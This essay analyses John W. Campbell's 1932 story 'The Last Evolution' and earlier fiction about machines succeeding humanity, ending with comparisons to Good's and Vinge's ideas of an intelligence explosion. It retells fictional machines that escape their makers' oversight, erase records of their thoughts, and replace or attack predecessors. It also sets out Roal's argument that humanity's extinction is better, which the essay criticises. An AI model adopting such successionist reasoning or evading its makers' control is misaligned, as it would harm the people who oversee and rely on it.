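# John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) and the idea of machines as humanity's successors

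## Machine successors before 1932, and the young Campbell

*The Last Evolution* (1932) is a science fiction short story by the American writer John W. Campbell, Jr. In the year 2538, thinking machines do nearly all of humanity's work and live contentedly beside the people who made them. When living invaders arrive from another star, the machines design better and better machines to try to save the human race. They fail, and the machines' descendants inherit the solar system. The scientist Roal, one of the last two humans alive, says of this outcome that "it is better".

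Amazing Stories (1932), a monthly that sold for 25 cents, printed the story on pages 414 to 421 of its August issue, with an illustration by Leo Morey. Campbell was 22. In a blurb above the text, the editor calls him "our young author" and wonders how many people "would be willing to forego their human weaknesses" to reach the highest state of evolution. The blurb fits the story badly, because the humans die and machines reach that state without them.

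Campbell had been selling fiction since his teens. Amazing Stories lost the manuscript of the first story it bought from him, so his second sale, "When the Atoms Failed", became his debut in January 1930. SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr* ranks him in those years as the chief rival of E. E. "Doc" Smith in galactic epics, stories of ever larger battles fought with ever less plausible weapons. In September 1937 the publishers Street & Smith made him editor of Astounding, later renamed Analog. He wrote almost no fiction after that, and he remained editor until his death in 1971. He discovered Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein for the magazine, among others. Asimov always credited him with at least a share in the Three Laws of Robotics, which require the robots in Asimov's stories to protect and obey humans. The SF Encyclopedia entry judges that no other individual did more to shape modern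 American science fiction.

Campbell studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Duke University, and took a degree in physics. One of his teachers at MIT was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The evidence that Wiener taught him is a page in Hey and Pápay's *The Computing Universe* (2014), which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a historical chapter on self-reproducing machines, cites in a footnote. The footnote contains no suggestion that Campbell picked up the idea of machine successors in Wiener's classroom, and Wiener did not publish his book on cybernetics until 1948.

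Machine succession means the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading form of intelligence, whether by violence, decline or consent. The idea was almost seventy years old by 1932. Writers before Campbell disagreed about what would end human rule and whether people should welcome it.

### Samuel Butler's mechanical kingdom

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in the back country of Canterbury province. He began by arguing that machinery had developed from the simple lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, at a pace no animal or plant could match. He borrowed the vocabulary of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old. In Butler's account, vegetable life had developed out of the mineral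 kingdom, animal life had followed, and now a mechanical kingdom had begun. Usefulness to people played the role of natural selection in this kingdom, since machines that served human purposes multiplied and changed. Butler thought clocks might one day go extinct like the great reptiles and leave the watch as the only surviving type.

Butler asked what creature would follow man in the supremacy of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He argued that inventors were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect had done for the human race. He expected these successors to be better than people as well as stronger, with no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, links this superiority to their lack of emotion.

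Butler imagined machines taking over without killing anyone. Humans become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and they are probably better off for it, since a sensible owner treats useful animals well. The machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them, so the interests of the two races are inseparable. This protects humans only until the machines acquire reproductive organs of their own, and Butler pointed out that machinery already helped to make machinery and that people wanted it to do more. Much of the later fiction builds on the idea that human safety rests on a dependence that human inventors are working to remove.

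After promising his readers a comfortable servitude to machines, Butler demanded "war to the death" against all of them. He argued that anyone who objected that society could no longer manage without machines only proved that the servitude had begun. Taken literally, this is strong disapproval of machine succession, but it is unclear how serious he was, because in the same letter he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". Some reviewers of his later work took the whole argument as a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied.

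The later work was the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler recalled in a preface to the novel that the letter was the first part of it he wrote. The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery long ago, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them, *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise opens by imagining an observer with no knowledge of physical science who sees the young earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust. He would have declared it impossible for conscious creatures ever to come from it. He would have been wrong, so machines' present lack of consciousness is no guarantee that they will always lack it. The people of Erewhon did what the 1863 letter advised, and they remain masters of their country because they gave up the machines in time.

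### Revolt, self-improvement and extinction, 1920 to 1929

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek replaced Butler's gentle takeover with a massacre. His play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, gave English the word "robot". Čapek's robots are biochemical and look human. A factory makes them as cheap workers, unable to feel or reproduce, until one of its scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and rise against them, at a time when human births have collapsed for reasons the play never explains. The last people alive, besieged in the factory, seem to have one advantage left. New robots can't be made without a secret formula for their living material, so without it the robots will die out too. The robots depend on humans as Butler's machines did, but only for the document containing this formula,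 which the besieged humans then find no longer exists.

One man, Alquist, outlives the rest. He meets two robots who seem to have developed love and a human way of reproducing, which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* reads as leaving some hope that human-like life will continue. Čapek does not approve of the robots' victory, but he makes it bearable for the audience by having the robots start to resemble the humans they defeated. The play became famous within a few years, and Winston Churchill referred to it in a 1931 essay on the next fifty years.

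The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal welcomed the idea of a mechanical successor to ordinary humans in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a serious attempt at long-range prediction. The three enemies of the title are physical nature, the human body and human psychology. To overcome the limits of the body, he expected people to replace more and more of their organs with artificial ones. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote, whereas "mechanical man" only looks like a break with organic evolution and is really "more in the true tradition of a further evolution". In Bernal's account, ordinary humans lose their dominance because they decide to become something else. He thought the main obstacle was the "distaste and hatred" that mechanisation had already aroused, and he wanted people to overcome it. He also allowed that humanity might divide, with one race following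 the natural path and another the technological one.

Bernal is a borderline case of machine succession. Machine bodies replace human ones, but the minds in them descend continuously from human minds. He did not propose an independent line of artificial beings. Synthetic life would assist human activity, and people would let it evolve freely only as an experiment. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* puts his outlook close to Campbell's, and both men present the machine as the heir to evolution. But no human mind passes into a machine in Campbell's story, so the blurb that Amazing Stories printed in 1932 fits Bernal's book better.

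In the same year as Bernal's book, the British writer S. Fowler Wright published "Automata" in the American magazine Weird Tales. It may be the first story in the American pulps to take up machine evolution. In the far future, machines stop needing people to service them. They reproduce, and then they design their own offspring. This self-design, in which machines build better machines that then do the same, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. It ends the machines' dependence on humans, which Butler's humans could still rely on, and the human race goes extinct.

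Wright presents the takeover as the next stage of evolution, inevitable unless a war "sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" had come first. Butler had proposed such destruction as a policy, whereas Wright treats it as a stroke of luck that never came. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* reads the story as a warning about consequences that nobody can foresee. Wright wrote that people who stood in adoration around the machines of the early twentieth century could no more conceive what would follow than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could foresee a cathedral dome. But his choice of a cathedral to represent the successors suggests that he did not view them only with dread.

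The chapter compares these works with Campbell's because they share a theme, but it offers no evidence that he had read any of them. His own earlier fiction is a more reliable guide to the origins of "The Last Evolution."

### "The Metal Horde"

Campbell was 19 when Amazing Stories published *The Metal Horde* (Campbell, 1930) in April 1930. It was his first story about thinking machines, and in it they are the enemy. The story is set in 1961, when Earth, Mars and Venus form a single state under a scientist-president, Steven Waterson. A fleet of metal ships lands on Mars after a journey of sixteen hundred years from the direction of Sirius. The defenders assume that men of some kind are flying the ships.

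The rate of production frightens them. Fifty-eight portable factories dig up the Martian soil, transmute it into whatever elements they need, and each release a finished fighting ship every eleven seconds. Other machines build new transports, complete with factories and worker machines, which then start building too. Humanity is proud of its own mass production but cannot keep up. It destroys one fleet after another, but each time a larger one follows, until more than two hundred million ships surround Venus and start dragging the planet out of its orbit towards the sun.

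Waterson wins by cutting off the Sirian ships' power. The ships run on energy from the disintegration of matter, and he invents a "de-activating field" that changes the curvature of space so that matter can no longer turn into energy. A Sirian ship inside the field loses its engine and weapons and drifts until a human ship destroys it. More than fifteen million people have died by the end of the war.

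Human scientists learn who their enemy was only after the victory, when they examine the great sphere at the centre of the fleet. The enemy's history is one of machines gradually coming to design themselves, beginning with a mistake. On a planet of Sirius, a race much like humanity kept improving its calculating machines. One man used them to design a better calculator but stated the problem wrongly. The resulting device could handle only simple problems, but when he fed it irrelevant data, it picked out the facts that mattered, which no machine had done before. Machines on that planet already built other machines, and soon they designed them too. Within a decade, one machine could originate problems as well as solve them.

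This brain filled a building and was bolted to the ground, so its makers' one remaining advantage was that they could move. Then it worked out how to release the energy of matter, a problem nobody had given it. With this new source of power, it designed a second brain that could move.

Some of the Sirians saw the danger. They studied their own brains until they discovered how to give a machine "devotion, loyalty, or gratitude", then built one. The loyal machine told them to destroy the existing brains and build new ones of its own kind. By then it was too late to stop the mobile brain, which erased the record that had let its makers read its thoughts and escaped to the outermost planet. It returned with an armed fleet and wiped out the population in a week. A few survivors, hidden in an artificial world ten miles across, eventually destroyed it and helped its rival successors, who each wanted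 supreme power, to ruin one another. The last of these successors fled towards our sun.

Butler's machines are admirable because they have no passions, and Čapek's become murderous once a scientist gives them some. Campbell's Sirians run into trouble because they made a machine that was not loyal before they worked out how to make one that was.

The narrator, David Gale, concludes that man "will never experiment on the lines of the machine-brain", and the victors destroy the captured brain without studying it. They do keep the worker machines, refitted for radio control. Gale's warning is weaker than he suggests, because Waterson needed many weeks of work from a calculating machine to develop his field. That machine is a distant descendant of the "integraph" that MIT built in 1927, and Gale grants that it "has intelligence of a sort". The Sirians had also started with calculating machines.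 Gale even briefly takes the enemy's side when he considers why a machine should want to live. He reflects that machines have at least eliminated struggle, so a machine has "less reason to pass out of existence than we have".

That remark is already close to the 1932 story, which reverses most other elements of the 1930 one. The invaders are now living beings whom only machines can defeat, whereas in 1930 living beings defeated invading machines by ingenuity. Self-design, the
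source of the danger in the first story, becomes the defence in the second. The Sirians built a loyal machine too late to help them, and "The Last Evolution" begins with a whole society of such machines, which serve their makers willingly but cannot save them.

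## The story of August 1932: its events and its argument

### The world of 2538

The machines of Campbell's story have been able to think, act and work on their own since at least 2500. Engineers first gave them an artificial ear, later an eye, and much later a brain. Their makers designed them to help and cooperate, and they live among themselves "very happily, and contentedly" while easily supplying all humanity's needs. Humans and machines each have rulers, and nobody mentions a quarrel between them.

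Most humans are "quite useless", because no productive work remains for them. They play games, hold athletic contests and fight mock battles, since a million years of struggle has left them with more energy than a peaceful life requires. A few explore other planets, and even fewer do science. These scientists still matter, because humans and machines have different kinds of imagination. A machine works out what must follow from a known fact, slowly and always correctly, while a human can vaguely glimpse a result without knowing how to get there.

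Few humans are left in the story. Campbell puts the population at close to ten billion in 2100 and "a scant two millions" by 2500. The first figure was a good guess for 1932, as the United Nations (2024) projects about 10.2 billion people at the end of this century. The second means a 5,000-fold fall in 400 years, or about 2.1% a year, which halves the population every 33 years. At that rate the last human would have died around 3180 even without an invasion. Campbell gives no cause for the decline. Thinking machines can hardly have started it, because they joined in scientific research only about a century before the story opens, but simpler machines may have contributed.

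### The invasion

The alien invaders, whom the narrator calls the Outsiders, are squat, powerful creatures with horny shells and three eyes. Their machines have almost no intelligence, but they draw their power from the annihilation of matter, which also drove the Sirian ships in "The Metal Horde". Humans have known about this "Ultimate Energy" for six hundred years without learning to release it.

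A scouting fleet of a hundred ships attacks a transport-machine on its way from Mars to Earth. The machines have no memory of war. They struggle to understand why anyone would destroy "merely that they might possess", when sharing the goods would be easier. They accept that this is an invasion because Roal, one of the two greatest human scientists, tells them so, and "life alone can understand life". Within hours they turn blasting charges and furnace heaters into weapons and destroy half the fleet in space.

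The other fifty ships reach Earth and sweep pale green beams over settlements in Colorado, the Sahara and the Gobi. The beams burn out human nerves and kill every plant, animal and microbe in their path, but do not harm machines. Fresh torpedoes bring down the fifty ships, but nearly ten thousand more ships are a few days away.

Roal notices that the invading Outsiders have made a mistake. They think Earth's machines are tools under human control and hope to capture and use them, so they leave their "deadliest enemy" alone. In the Amazing Stories text, he says of this danger that "they don't realize it". Project Gutenberg's free online text follows a March 1961 reprint that omits the word "don't", so there Roal says that the Outsiders do realize the danger, which contradicts the rest of his explanation.

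### From F-1 to the golden sphere

While Roal is still speaking, the machine X-5638 copies the invaders' force-screen inside its own body, using elements it has transmuted from the soil. Nearly all the machines then work on building a new brain, F-1, that pools the memories of the science-machines. They finish it in a day. It holds the results of six centuries of human research and a century of joint research in every branch of science.

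All this knowledge does not give F-1 the Ultimate Energy. Once awake, it asks Roal what he is thinking about, and he says hydrogen. A hydrogen atom has one proton and one electron, which attract each other and, in the story's physics, would destroy each other if they touched. Yet the electron drops closer in steps, giving off a flash of radiation at each one, and then stops as if it had met a wall. Roal wonders whether the electric force curves space, and whether an electron that got past the wall would end up with the proton "in a new space". He gets no further. F-1 replies that no logic could reach this step by working forwards, but that working backwards "it is perfect".

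F-1 uses the idea to build F-2, a small torpedo of bluish metal that runs on the Ultimate Energy. Starting F-2 burns out F-1's generators and melts a science-machine that has come too close. F-2 reports that F-1 could be repaired, but adds, "It is not worth it, my type is better," and dissolves F-1 atom by atom. Nobody objects, perhaps because F-2 already holds all of F-1's memories.

F-2 next builds a ruler, C-R-U-1, to coordinate the defence. F-2 also reproduces the green death beam and tries it on a guinea pig, which dies. It can see no way to screen living things from the beam and says, "I believe there is none." Although the narrator has said that machines always reach the correct conclusion eventually, F-2 realizes too late that the Outsiders do have such a screen.

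C-R-U-1 directs the machines to build an automatic factory, which produces almost ten thousand tiny fighting machines within hours. They fight a similar number of giant ships on even terms and begin killing the crews with the green beam, until the Outsiders raise their screen. The remaining fighters throw themselves at the enemy and disappear. The Outsiders still have 9,633 ships, which form a line from pole to pole and sweep the Earth, killing all life.

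In Denver, Roal and his colleague Trest are waiting to die when F-2 arrives with six machines. F-2 has now worked out how to make the screen, but the machines can generate only enough of it to protect two people. The screen holds until projectors on the ground drive the fleet away, but by then no life remains on Earth outside it.

The Outsiders have killed humanity, and the machines have fought them throughout. The machines sacrifice themselves for people even though they can already build other machines without human help. Their loyalty therefore does not rest on a practical need for humans, which Butler thought protected people and which the machines in Wright's "Automata" outgrow.

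The machines still need human ideas. Under the dome, Roal predicts that the final stage of evolution will be a machine of "pure, living force", and F-2 goes out to make what Roal has "hinted". It builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and, during a violent storm, produces a white globe about a foot across. The globe tells F-2 that beings of matter are inefficient. "I can exist quite alone," it says, and fires. F-2 dodges, and a stronger beam from the power plant shrinks the globe to nothing.

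F-2 tries again, with C-R-U-1 beside it, and by sunrise a golden sphere is floating over the plant. Campbell does not explain what F-2 did differently. The sphere tells F-2 that it "came near destroying all things" on the first attempt. Then the sphere doubles in size, gives everyone present a rush of well-being, and leaves to deal with the Outsiders.

The sphere finds the Outsiders on their way to Mars. Their weapons have no effect on it, and it has already decided that it need not destroy them. It turns their flagship inside out and back again without damaging it, then locks everything aboard so that nothing can ever move or change. It orders the Outsiders home, and they go. Campbell does not say what happened to the flagship's crew, so the sphere may have been less merciful than its speech suggests. Countless more beings of force, the intelligences of pure energy that succeed the metal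 machines, later fill the solar system.

### Roal's argument

When the fleet has gone, Trest asks Roal, "We are alive—but is it worth it?" Roal answers with a short speech. Roal's argument, as the case he makes there may be called, has five premises:

1. Machines can transform themselves overnight, whereas life needs thousands of years.
2. Man is fragile. He is subject to disease and permanent death, and even a slight injury can make him useless.
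3. Man is a parasite, who lived first on the energy that plants store and then on the food that machines made for him.
4. Life can begin when chemicals mix by accident. A machine complex enough to copy itself cannot, so life had to come first and build it.
5. Life has now done this "duty", and any humans who remained would hold the machines back and divert their energies.

From these premises Campbell's scientist concludes that Nature has "economically" removed the parasite, and that "it is better".

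The events partly support the premise about speed. F-1 and F-2 took about a day to solve a problem that had baffled humans for centuries. But the machines had also been baffled by it through a hundred years of joint research, until an invasion forced them to try something new and Roal told F-1 about hydrogen. *Retro Review* (2013), an essay on a science fiction blog, says the machines would clearly have evolved this way anyway. That seems too confident, since they were contented before the Outsiders came, and the story mentions no earlier plan of theirs to redesign themselves.

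Roal exaggerates human fragility. The narrator has said that in 2538 doctors or machines can revive anyone who dies in a normal way, if decay has not set in. Roal himself is 150 years old. The clearest case of an injury making a character useless is that of F-1, a machine, which F-2 could have repaired.

The word "parasite" fits humans badly as well. They live off the machines, but the machines find the work easy, and humans give something in return. Roal's thoughts about hydrogen led to the Ultimate Energy, and his phrase about living force led to the golden sphere. He uses that phrase in the same speech in which he says that humans would only hold the machines back. The Outsiders have also killed all the plants, which lived off nobody and which Roal treats as the original providers. He gives no reason why the plants' end should be better.

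Even if Roal is right that life can arise by chance and complex machines cannot, it follows only that machines needed living makers, not that making them was life's task. Plants had to exist before the animals that eat them, but nobody infers that plants have completed their duty and can disappear. Roal turns a sequence of events into a duty by treating Nature as someone who assigns work and removes the workers when it is done.

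The Outsiders destroyed humanity to take the planets, although Roal credits the machines' succession to Nature's economy. The golden sphere blames the Outsiders, calling them a "life-form of greed" that destroyed "the great race that created us". The machines survived partly because the Outsiders mistook them for useful equipment. If the invaders had understood what Roal understood, they would have had good reason to attack the machines as well.

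The timing of Roal's approval is also awkward, because he calls man's end better only after it has happened. Before the main fleet arrived, machines already changed quickly, humans were fragile and dependent on them, and life's supposed duty was complete, since F-2 existed. If the argument is sound, it was sound on the eve of the battle, when it would have counted against defending humanity at all. Yet Roal was then working on the defence, and had told the machines that they "must defend man".

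Roal and Trest also have no alternative to consider. Two survivors cannot consent for the two million dead, and only Roal approves, since Trest never answers him. Just before the speech, Roal says it is a pity that men would not spread to other planets, which might have saved some of them. Nobody asks whether the human race could be brought back by the machines, which hold all human knowledge of biology, or later by a sphere of apparently limitless power.

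F-2 replies to the speech with "We have failed." It agrees with Roal that man and life are gone, but calls this the defeat of everything the machines were trying to do and promises to carry on in humanity's name. F-2's superiority is supposed to make the outcome good, but F-2 itself does not describe it that way. At the end it does say that Roal's words were true, but the reason it gives is that the last evolution has taken place, which confirms his prediction without settling whether the outcome was better.

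The white globe is the strongest objection to Roal's argument. It is a being of force, the kind of machine he predicted, and by his premises it is as good a successor as the golden sphere. It has left flesh behind and needs nobody. It even reasons as he does, finding its predecessor inefficient and trying to get rid of it. If it had won, Roal would have had to call that outcome better too, but F-2 destroys it. The golden sphere differs from the globe in its gratitude to its makers and its restraint towards its enemies, and Roal mentions neither quality in his argument.

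A weaker version of Roal's argument holds up better. When he still expects to die within half an hour, he says only that this is not the end of evolution, because "the children of men still live". This is a reasonable way to comfort a friend. F-2 and the golden sphere honour the people who made them, and something that humans valued does outlast humanity. But that makes the extinction less terrible than it might have been, not preferable to survival. Roal's speech begins with "perhaps it was ordained" and ends without any "perhaps".

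### The narrator and the coda

F-2 tells the story, though the reader learns this only near the end. The opening sentence introduces an unnamed narrator who is the last of its type, and for most of the story the narrator refers to F-2 as if to someone else. It also remembers watching the first attack beside its "two friends" Roal and Trest, before F-2 existed. This makes sense once the narrator names itself, because F-2 inherited the memories of all the science-machines.

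F-2 is writing roughly 125,000 years after the invasion. Campbell gives the interval as "five Great Years" and supplies the conversion to ordinary years himself. One Great Year is therefore about 25,000 years, close to the time the Earth's axis takes to trace one full circle against the stars. Some summaries give a much longer interval, such as the 625,000 years in *Retro Review*, which apparently took 125,000 years for one Great Year and multiplied by five.

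By this time the metal machines have died out, as the humans did. F-2, worn by time and oxidation, calls both kinds "poor and inefficient" and prepares to follow Roal and Trest into oblivion. One of the beings of force will carry F-2's record back to the Earth of long ago.

The last three paragraphs have a different speaker, who begins, "This I have treated as fictitious," and describes the story as excerpts from "certain records on thin sheets of metal". The events are still in this speaker's future, so the speaker must be someone in the past who has received F-2's record and published it as a story. The change of voice is easy to miss because Amazing Stories printed no break or heading before it. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) credits the narrator with the line "machines are indeed better than man", which comes from this unnamed writer.

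If F-2 had written that line, a machine would be ranking machines above its makers. But the judgment is the writer's, who has only read about them in a record that a machine composed. The claim is also narrower than Roal's, since one can think machines are better than humans without thinking it better that the humans should die.

The writer concludes that the future in the record "must be so" because machines are better, whereas Roal had argued that what had already happened was good. Neither inference is safe, and the events of the story also count against the writer's, since the Outsiders came close to winning with nearly mindless machines. The writer doesn't seem to expect readers to welcome this future, and presents the record as fiction because man needs hope as much as "food and air".

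## Campbell's later machine stories and the readings of "The Last Evolution"

Campbell's *Twilight* (1934), published two years after "The Last Evolution", took a much sadder view of machines that outlast their makers. It appeared in the November 1934 issue of Astounding Stories under the name Don A. Stuart, adapted from Campbell's wife's maiden name. NESFA Press, which later collected all the Stuart stories in one volume, says he wanted to keep a new style apart from the bombastic space opera then filling the magazines. The old style left little room for grief. Mullen (1994), in *Two Poets and an Engineer*, counts about 12,000 words of discussion in Campbell's debut, followed by a 5,000-word battle with Martians.

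### "Twilight"

On 9 December 1932 an estate agent named Jim Bendell picks up a stranger lying beside a road in Nevada. The stranger is Ares Sen Kenlin, a scientist from the year 3059. An experiment threw him seven million years into the future, and he overshot his own time on the way back. He describes cities that machines keep clean, lit and stocked with food, although nobody has lived in some of them for at least 150,000 years. These machines repair one another and order their own raw materials, but they do not think. People once had thinking machines, but somebody switched them off, and nobody now knows how to restart them.

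The last humans are small, gentle and brilliant, but they have lost almost all their curiosity. One of them works out quintuple integrals in his head, but only because Kenlin asks him to. They are also dying out. In San Francisco, a city of 100,000, one child is born each month. Some people there live for 3,000 years, but even if everyone did, twelve births a year could sustain a population of only 36,000.

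No other species can take over from humans. Humans wiped out the insects and the predators, then the weeds and the grazing animals, and finally the microbes. Killing the microbes emptied the sea. Dogs had grown clever enough to drive racing machines, but humans at the height of their powers lost interest in the dogs, which died out too.

Before he leaves, Kenlin deciphers some old records, starts five of the thinking machines and links them together. He orders them to build "a curious machine", even if it takes them a million years. Campbell doesn't show him discussing this with any of the people who live there. Kenlin says only that it "may help", without saying whom. He might mean the new machine to rouse the last humans, but he more likely means it to replace them, since he has just lamented that they have no successor.

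Kenlin, a lone visitor, arranges for a successor while mourning the humans, and he never says that their end is better. The machines he finds already have most of what Roal admired in 1932, since they do not fall ill or decay and do not need people. Kenlin finds them desolate because they carry on with work that no longer has a purpose. By his standard, lasting forever is not enough, and a successor must also be curious. In "The Last Evolution" humans still supplied the leaps of imagination that the machines lacked, but Kenlin wants a machine that can make those leaps itself.

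### "The Machine" and its sequels

In "The Machine", which Astounding published in February 1935, the machine refuses to succeed its makers. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts that a human-like race on the planet Dwranl designed a thinking machine and set it the task of making better versions of itself. The resulting machine looked after its makers so well that they lost the ability to look after themselves and began to treat it as a god. It concluded that its help was harming them, so it left.

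The Machine reached Earth in the 1950s and took over the work and the government there too. By the early 22nd century it sees the same decline, so it leaves again, after assuring people that the race will survive even if many individuals do not. Food and heat stop at once. Most people turn savage, and some become cannibals. A minority survives in an abandoned northern city, led by hobbyists such as Tal Mason, who had taught himself to build an aeroplane. But a few generations later their descendants drift south, where food grows wild, and start to worship the memory of the Machine.

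*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* calls this a darker image than the partnership of 1932. That fairly describes what dependence does to people, but the human race survives in the 1935 story. The Machine reasons more like Roal than its kindness suggests. Roal judges by the progress of evolution and the Machine by the good of the race, and both accept a great many deaths on those grounds. But Roal calls man a parasite for his dependence and approves of his removal, whereas the Machine blames itself for that dependence and removes itself.

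Lester del Rey, who introduced a later collection of Campbell's stories, recalled that the idea went against what science fiction readers of the time wanted, because they wanted machines to make everything easy. E. M. Forster had already raised the worry in 1909 in "The Machine Stops", a story in which people grow helpless inside a machine that provides everything.

Campbell continued the story twice that year. "The Invaders" (June) takes place three thousand years after the Machine's departure, when humans have become carefree and ignorant. Aliens enslave them and breed them selectively for strength or intelligence. "Rebellion" (July) is set another three thousand years later. A human official secretly breeds people for initiative, and their descendants drive the aliens off to Venus.

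These sequels depart further from "The Last Evolution" than "The Machine" does. In the 1932 story, Roal complains that man needs thousands of years to change himself. In the sequels, Campbell gives humans those thousands of years, and they prevail without a machine successor. A small elite makes the decisions, and its members exist only because others controlled who could have children.

### Reprints, critics and the rediscovery of 2026

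"Twilight" quickly overshadowed the 1932 story. Less than a year after "Twilight" appeared, Astounding Science Fiction (1935) billed another Stuart story, "Night", as the "long-awaited sequel" in its October issue. But Asimov, then a teenage fan, found the Stuart stories "too quiet, too downbeat, too moving", a remark Ryan Harvey quotes in Black Gate's *The Real "Twilight"*. Biographer Alec Nevala-Lee judged "Twilight" to be unlike almost anything Campbell had written before, and in 1970 the Science Fiction Writers of America voted it among the best stories from before their awards began.

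"The Last Evolution" survived through reprints. Amazing Stories reprinted it in March 1961 as a "classic reprint", and editors later chose it for anthologies such as Campbell's *Science Fiction: The Best of Yesterday*. In 1976 it opened *The Best of John W. Campbell*, which del Rey introduced. According to the contents list in Worlds Without End's *The Best of John W. Campbell*, "Twilight", "The Machine" and its two sequels come straight after it, so Kenlin's grief directly follows Roal's approval. Harvey bought the book when it was new and loved "Twilight", whose portrait of a dying race he still admires, but he doesn't much care for "The Last Evolution".

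Scholars of Campbell have also concentrated on the later work. Berger (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, describes the Stuart stories as "self-consciously historical and cosmological" and does not discuss "The Last Evolution". Berger later wrote a book on Campbell, from which Mullen takes the idea that Americans typically loved machinery but regretted what it did to their social relations. Campbell's fiction of 1932 to 1935 fits this idea well, with the regret growing stronger as he turns to writing as Stuart. Berger also stresses how much Campbell enjoyed argument for its own sake. Although Berger was describing Campbell's whole career, mostly as an editor, this is a reason not to treat Roal's speech as a statement of Campbell's own beliefs.

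The fullest scholarly comparison is in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* (2020). They find the story "more optimistic" than Wright's "Automata" because humans and machines cooperate and the machines do not cause humanity's extinction. That optimism is only about how machines will behave, since people die out in both stories. Taylor and Dorin also quote Roal's consoling words about the children of men rather than his later verdict that man's end is better, which makes the story seem gentler than it is.

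Project Gutenberg put "The Last Evolution" online in December 2008, having found no evidence that anyone had renewed the copyright. The website HiLoBrow serialised the story in late 2020, with a note calling Campbell a visionary editor who was also racist and conservative. More people rediscovered the story in June 2026. On 10 June, cf100clunk (2026) posted a link to the Gutenberg text on the technology forum Hacker News, under the title *The Last Evolution, by John W Campbell Jr. (1932)*. The next day, Boing Boing published a short post calling Campbell "an open fascist" and remarking that the story's closing line about machines being better than man "reads differently in 2026".

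In the brief Hacker News thread, one reader marvelled that a story from 1932 mentions atomic explosives, although Berger shows that atomic power was already a stock device in the magazines. Another pasted in an unsigned summary that says the story explores "the peaceful retirement of humanity by its own creations". Humanity's end is neither peaceful nor caused by its creations, since the Outsiders do the killing and the machines fight to prevent it. The phrase suits F-2 better, since the metal machines fade away quietly after their successors arrive.

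The summary may have confused the end of the story with its peaceful beginning. The automatically generated blurb on the story's Project Gutenberg page makes a related mistake when it attributes the fall in population to dependence on machines. Campbell never gives that cause in the 1932 story, and it sounds more like "The Machine".

### Is it a singularity story?

The same pasted summary calls "The Last Evolution" one of the earliest stories to explore a technological singularity, and *Retro Review* had already described the singularity as the story's theme in 2013. This claim is more defensible. The word became popular largely through Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.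 He called this a singularity because our existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

Vinge quotes a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

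Campbell's chain from F-1 to the golden sphere has the same outline. Machines design their successors, and they get from the first to the last within days. The maker also cannot understand its successor. When F-2 tries to read the mind of the white globe it has just made, the globe brushes F-2's thoughts aside.

But the chain does not keep speeding up, whereas Vinge expected each new intelligence to arrive on a "still-shorter time scale". The machines need a day to build F-1, and F-1 then builds F-2 apparently within minutes, but F-2 needs most of a day and a night to produce the golden sphere. Then the process stops, as Campbell's title implies, although Good's argument contains no reason for a last step. F-2 describes the beings of force as "eternal, and omniscient" and mentions no further improvement in 125,000 years.

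The story also lacks Good's starting point, a machine that beats humans at everything. Campbell's machines still depend on Roal for their imaginative leaps. Humans and machines improve the machines together, which may be why the improvement stops soon after the humans are gone.

Campbell does explain how each machine is better. F-2 tells the other machines that human memory is molecular and theirs is atomic, while its own is electronic and has no limit. The golden sphere stores its memory in the fabric of space. F-2 also has a far stronger source of energy than F-1. None of this explains why F-2 should be better at designing minds. Berger observes that science fiction writers of the period used atomic power as an almost magical way around the laws of nature. Campbell uses the Ultimate Energy in the same way, giving the machines more power and letting greater intelligence come with it.

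Good's short passage also has a gap, because a machine that designs better than any human may still improve on itself by less each time. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink like this, and being cleverer than humans does not guarantee them.

Vinge at least explains why machines would advance so quickly. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die. Humans can test it in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster still. Roal leaves out human invention. He compares the slow evolution of the human body with the overnight redesign of a machine, although people have also improved their situation by inventing things, including the machines he praises.

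The order of events also differs. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would end the human era, but in Campbell's story aliens end it before the golden sphere exists.

It is about right to call "The Last Evolution" "one of the earliest" stories to use the idea, since "Automata" and Campbell's own "The Metal Horde" already had machines that design machines. Of all these stories, "The Machine" comes closest to Good, because its makers explicitly order a machine to improve itself. The resemblance is not evidence that Good or Vinge had read any of them.

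The three writers also disagree about control. Good made his argument conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Campbell's machines are not tools either, but they are loyal by design. F-2 inherits this loyalty from F-1, but the white globe does not, and F-2 can stop it only by force.

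## The same argument in the debate over AI successionism, 1988 to 2026

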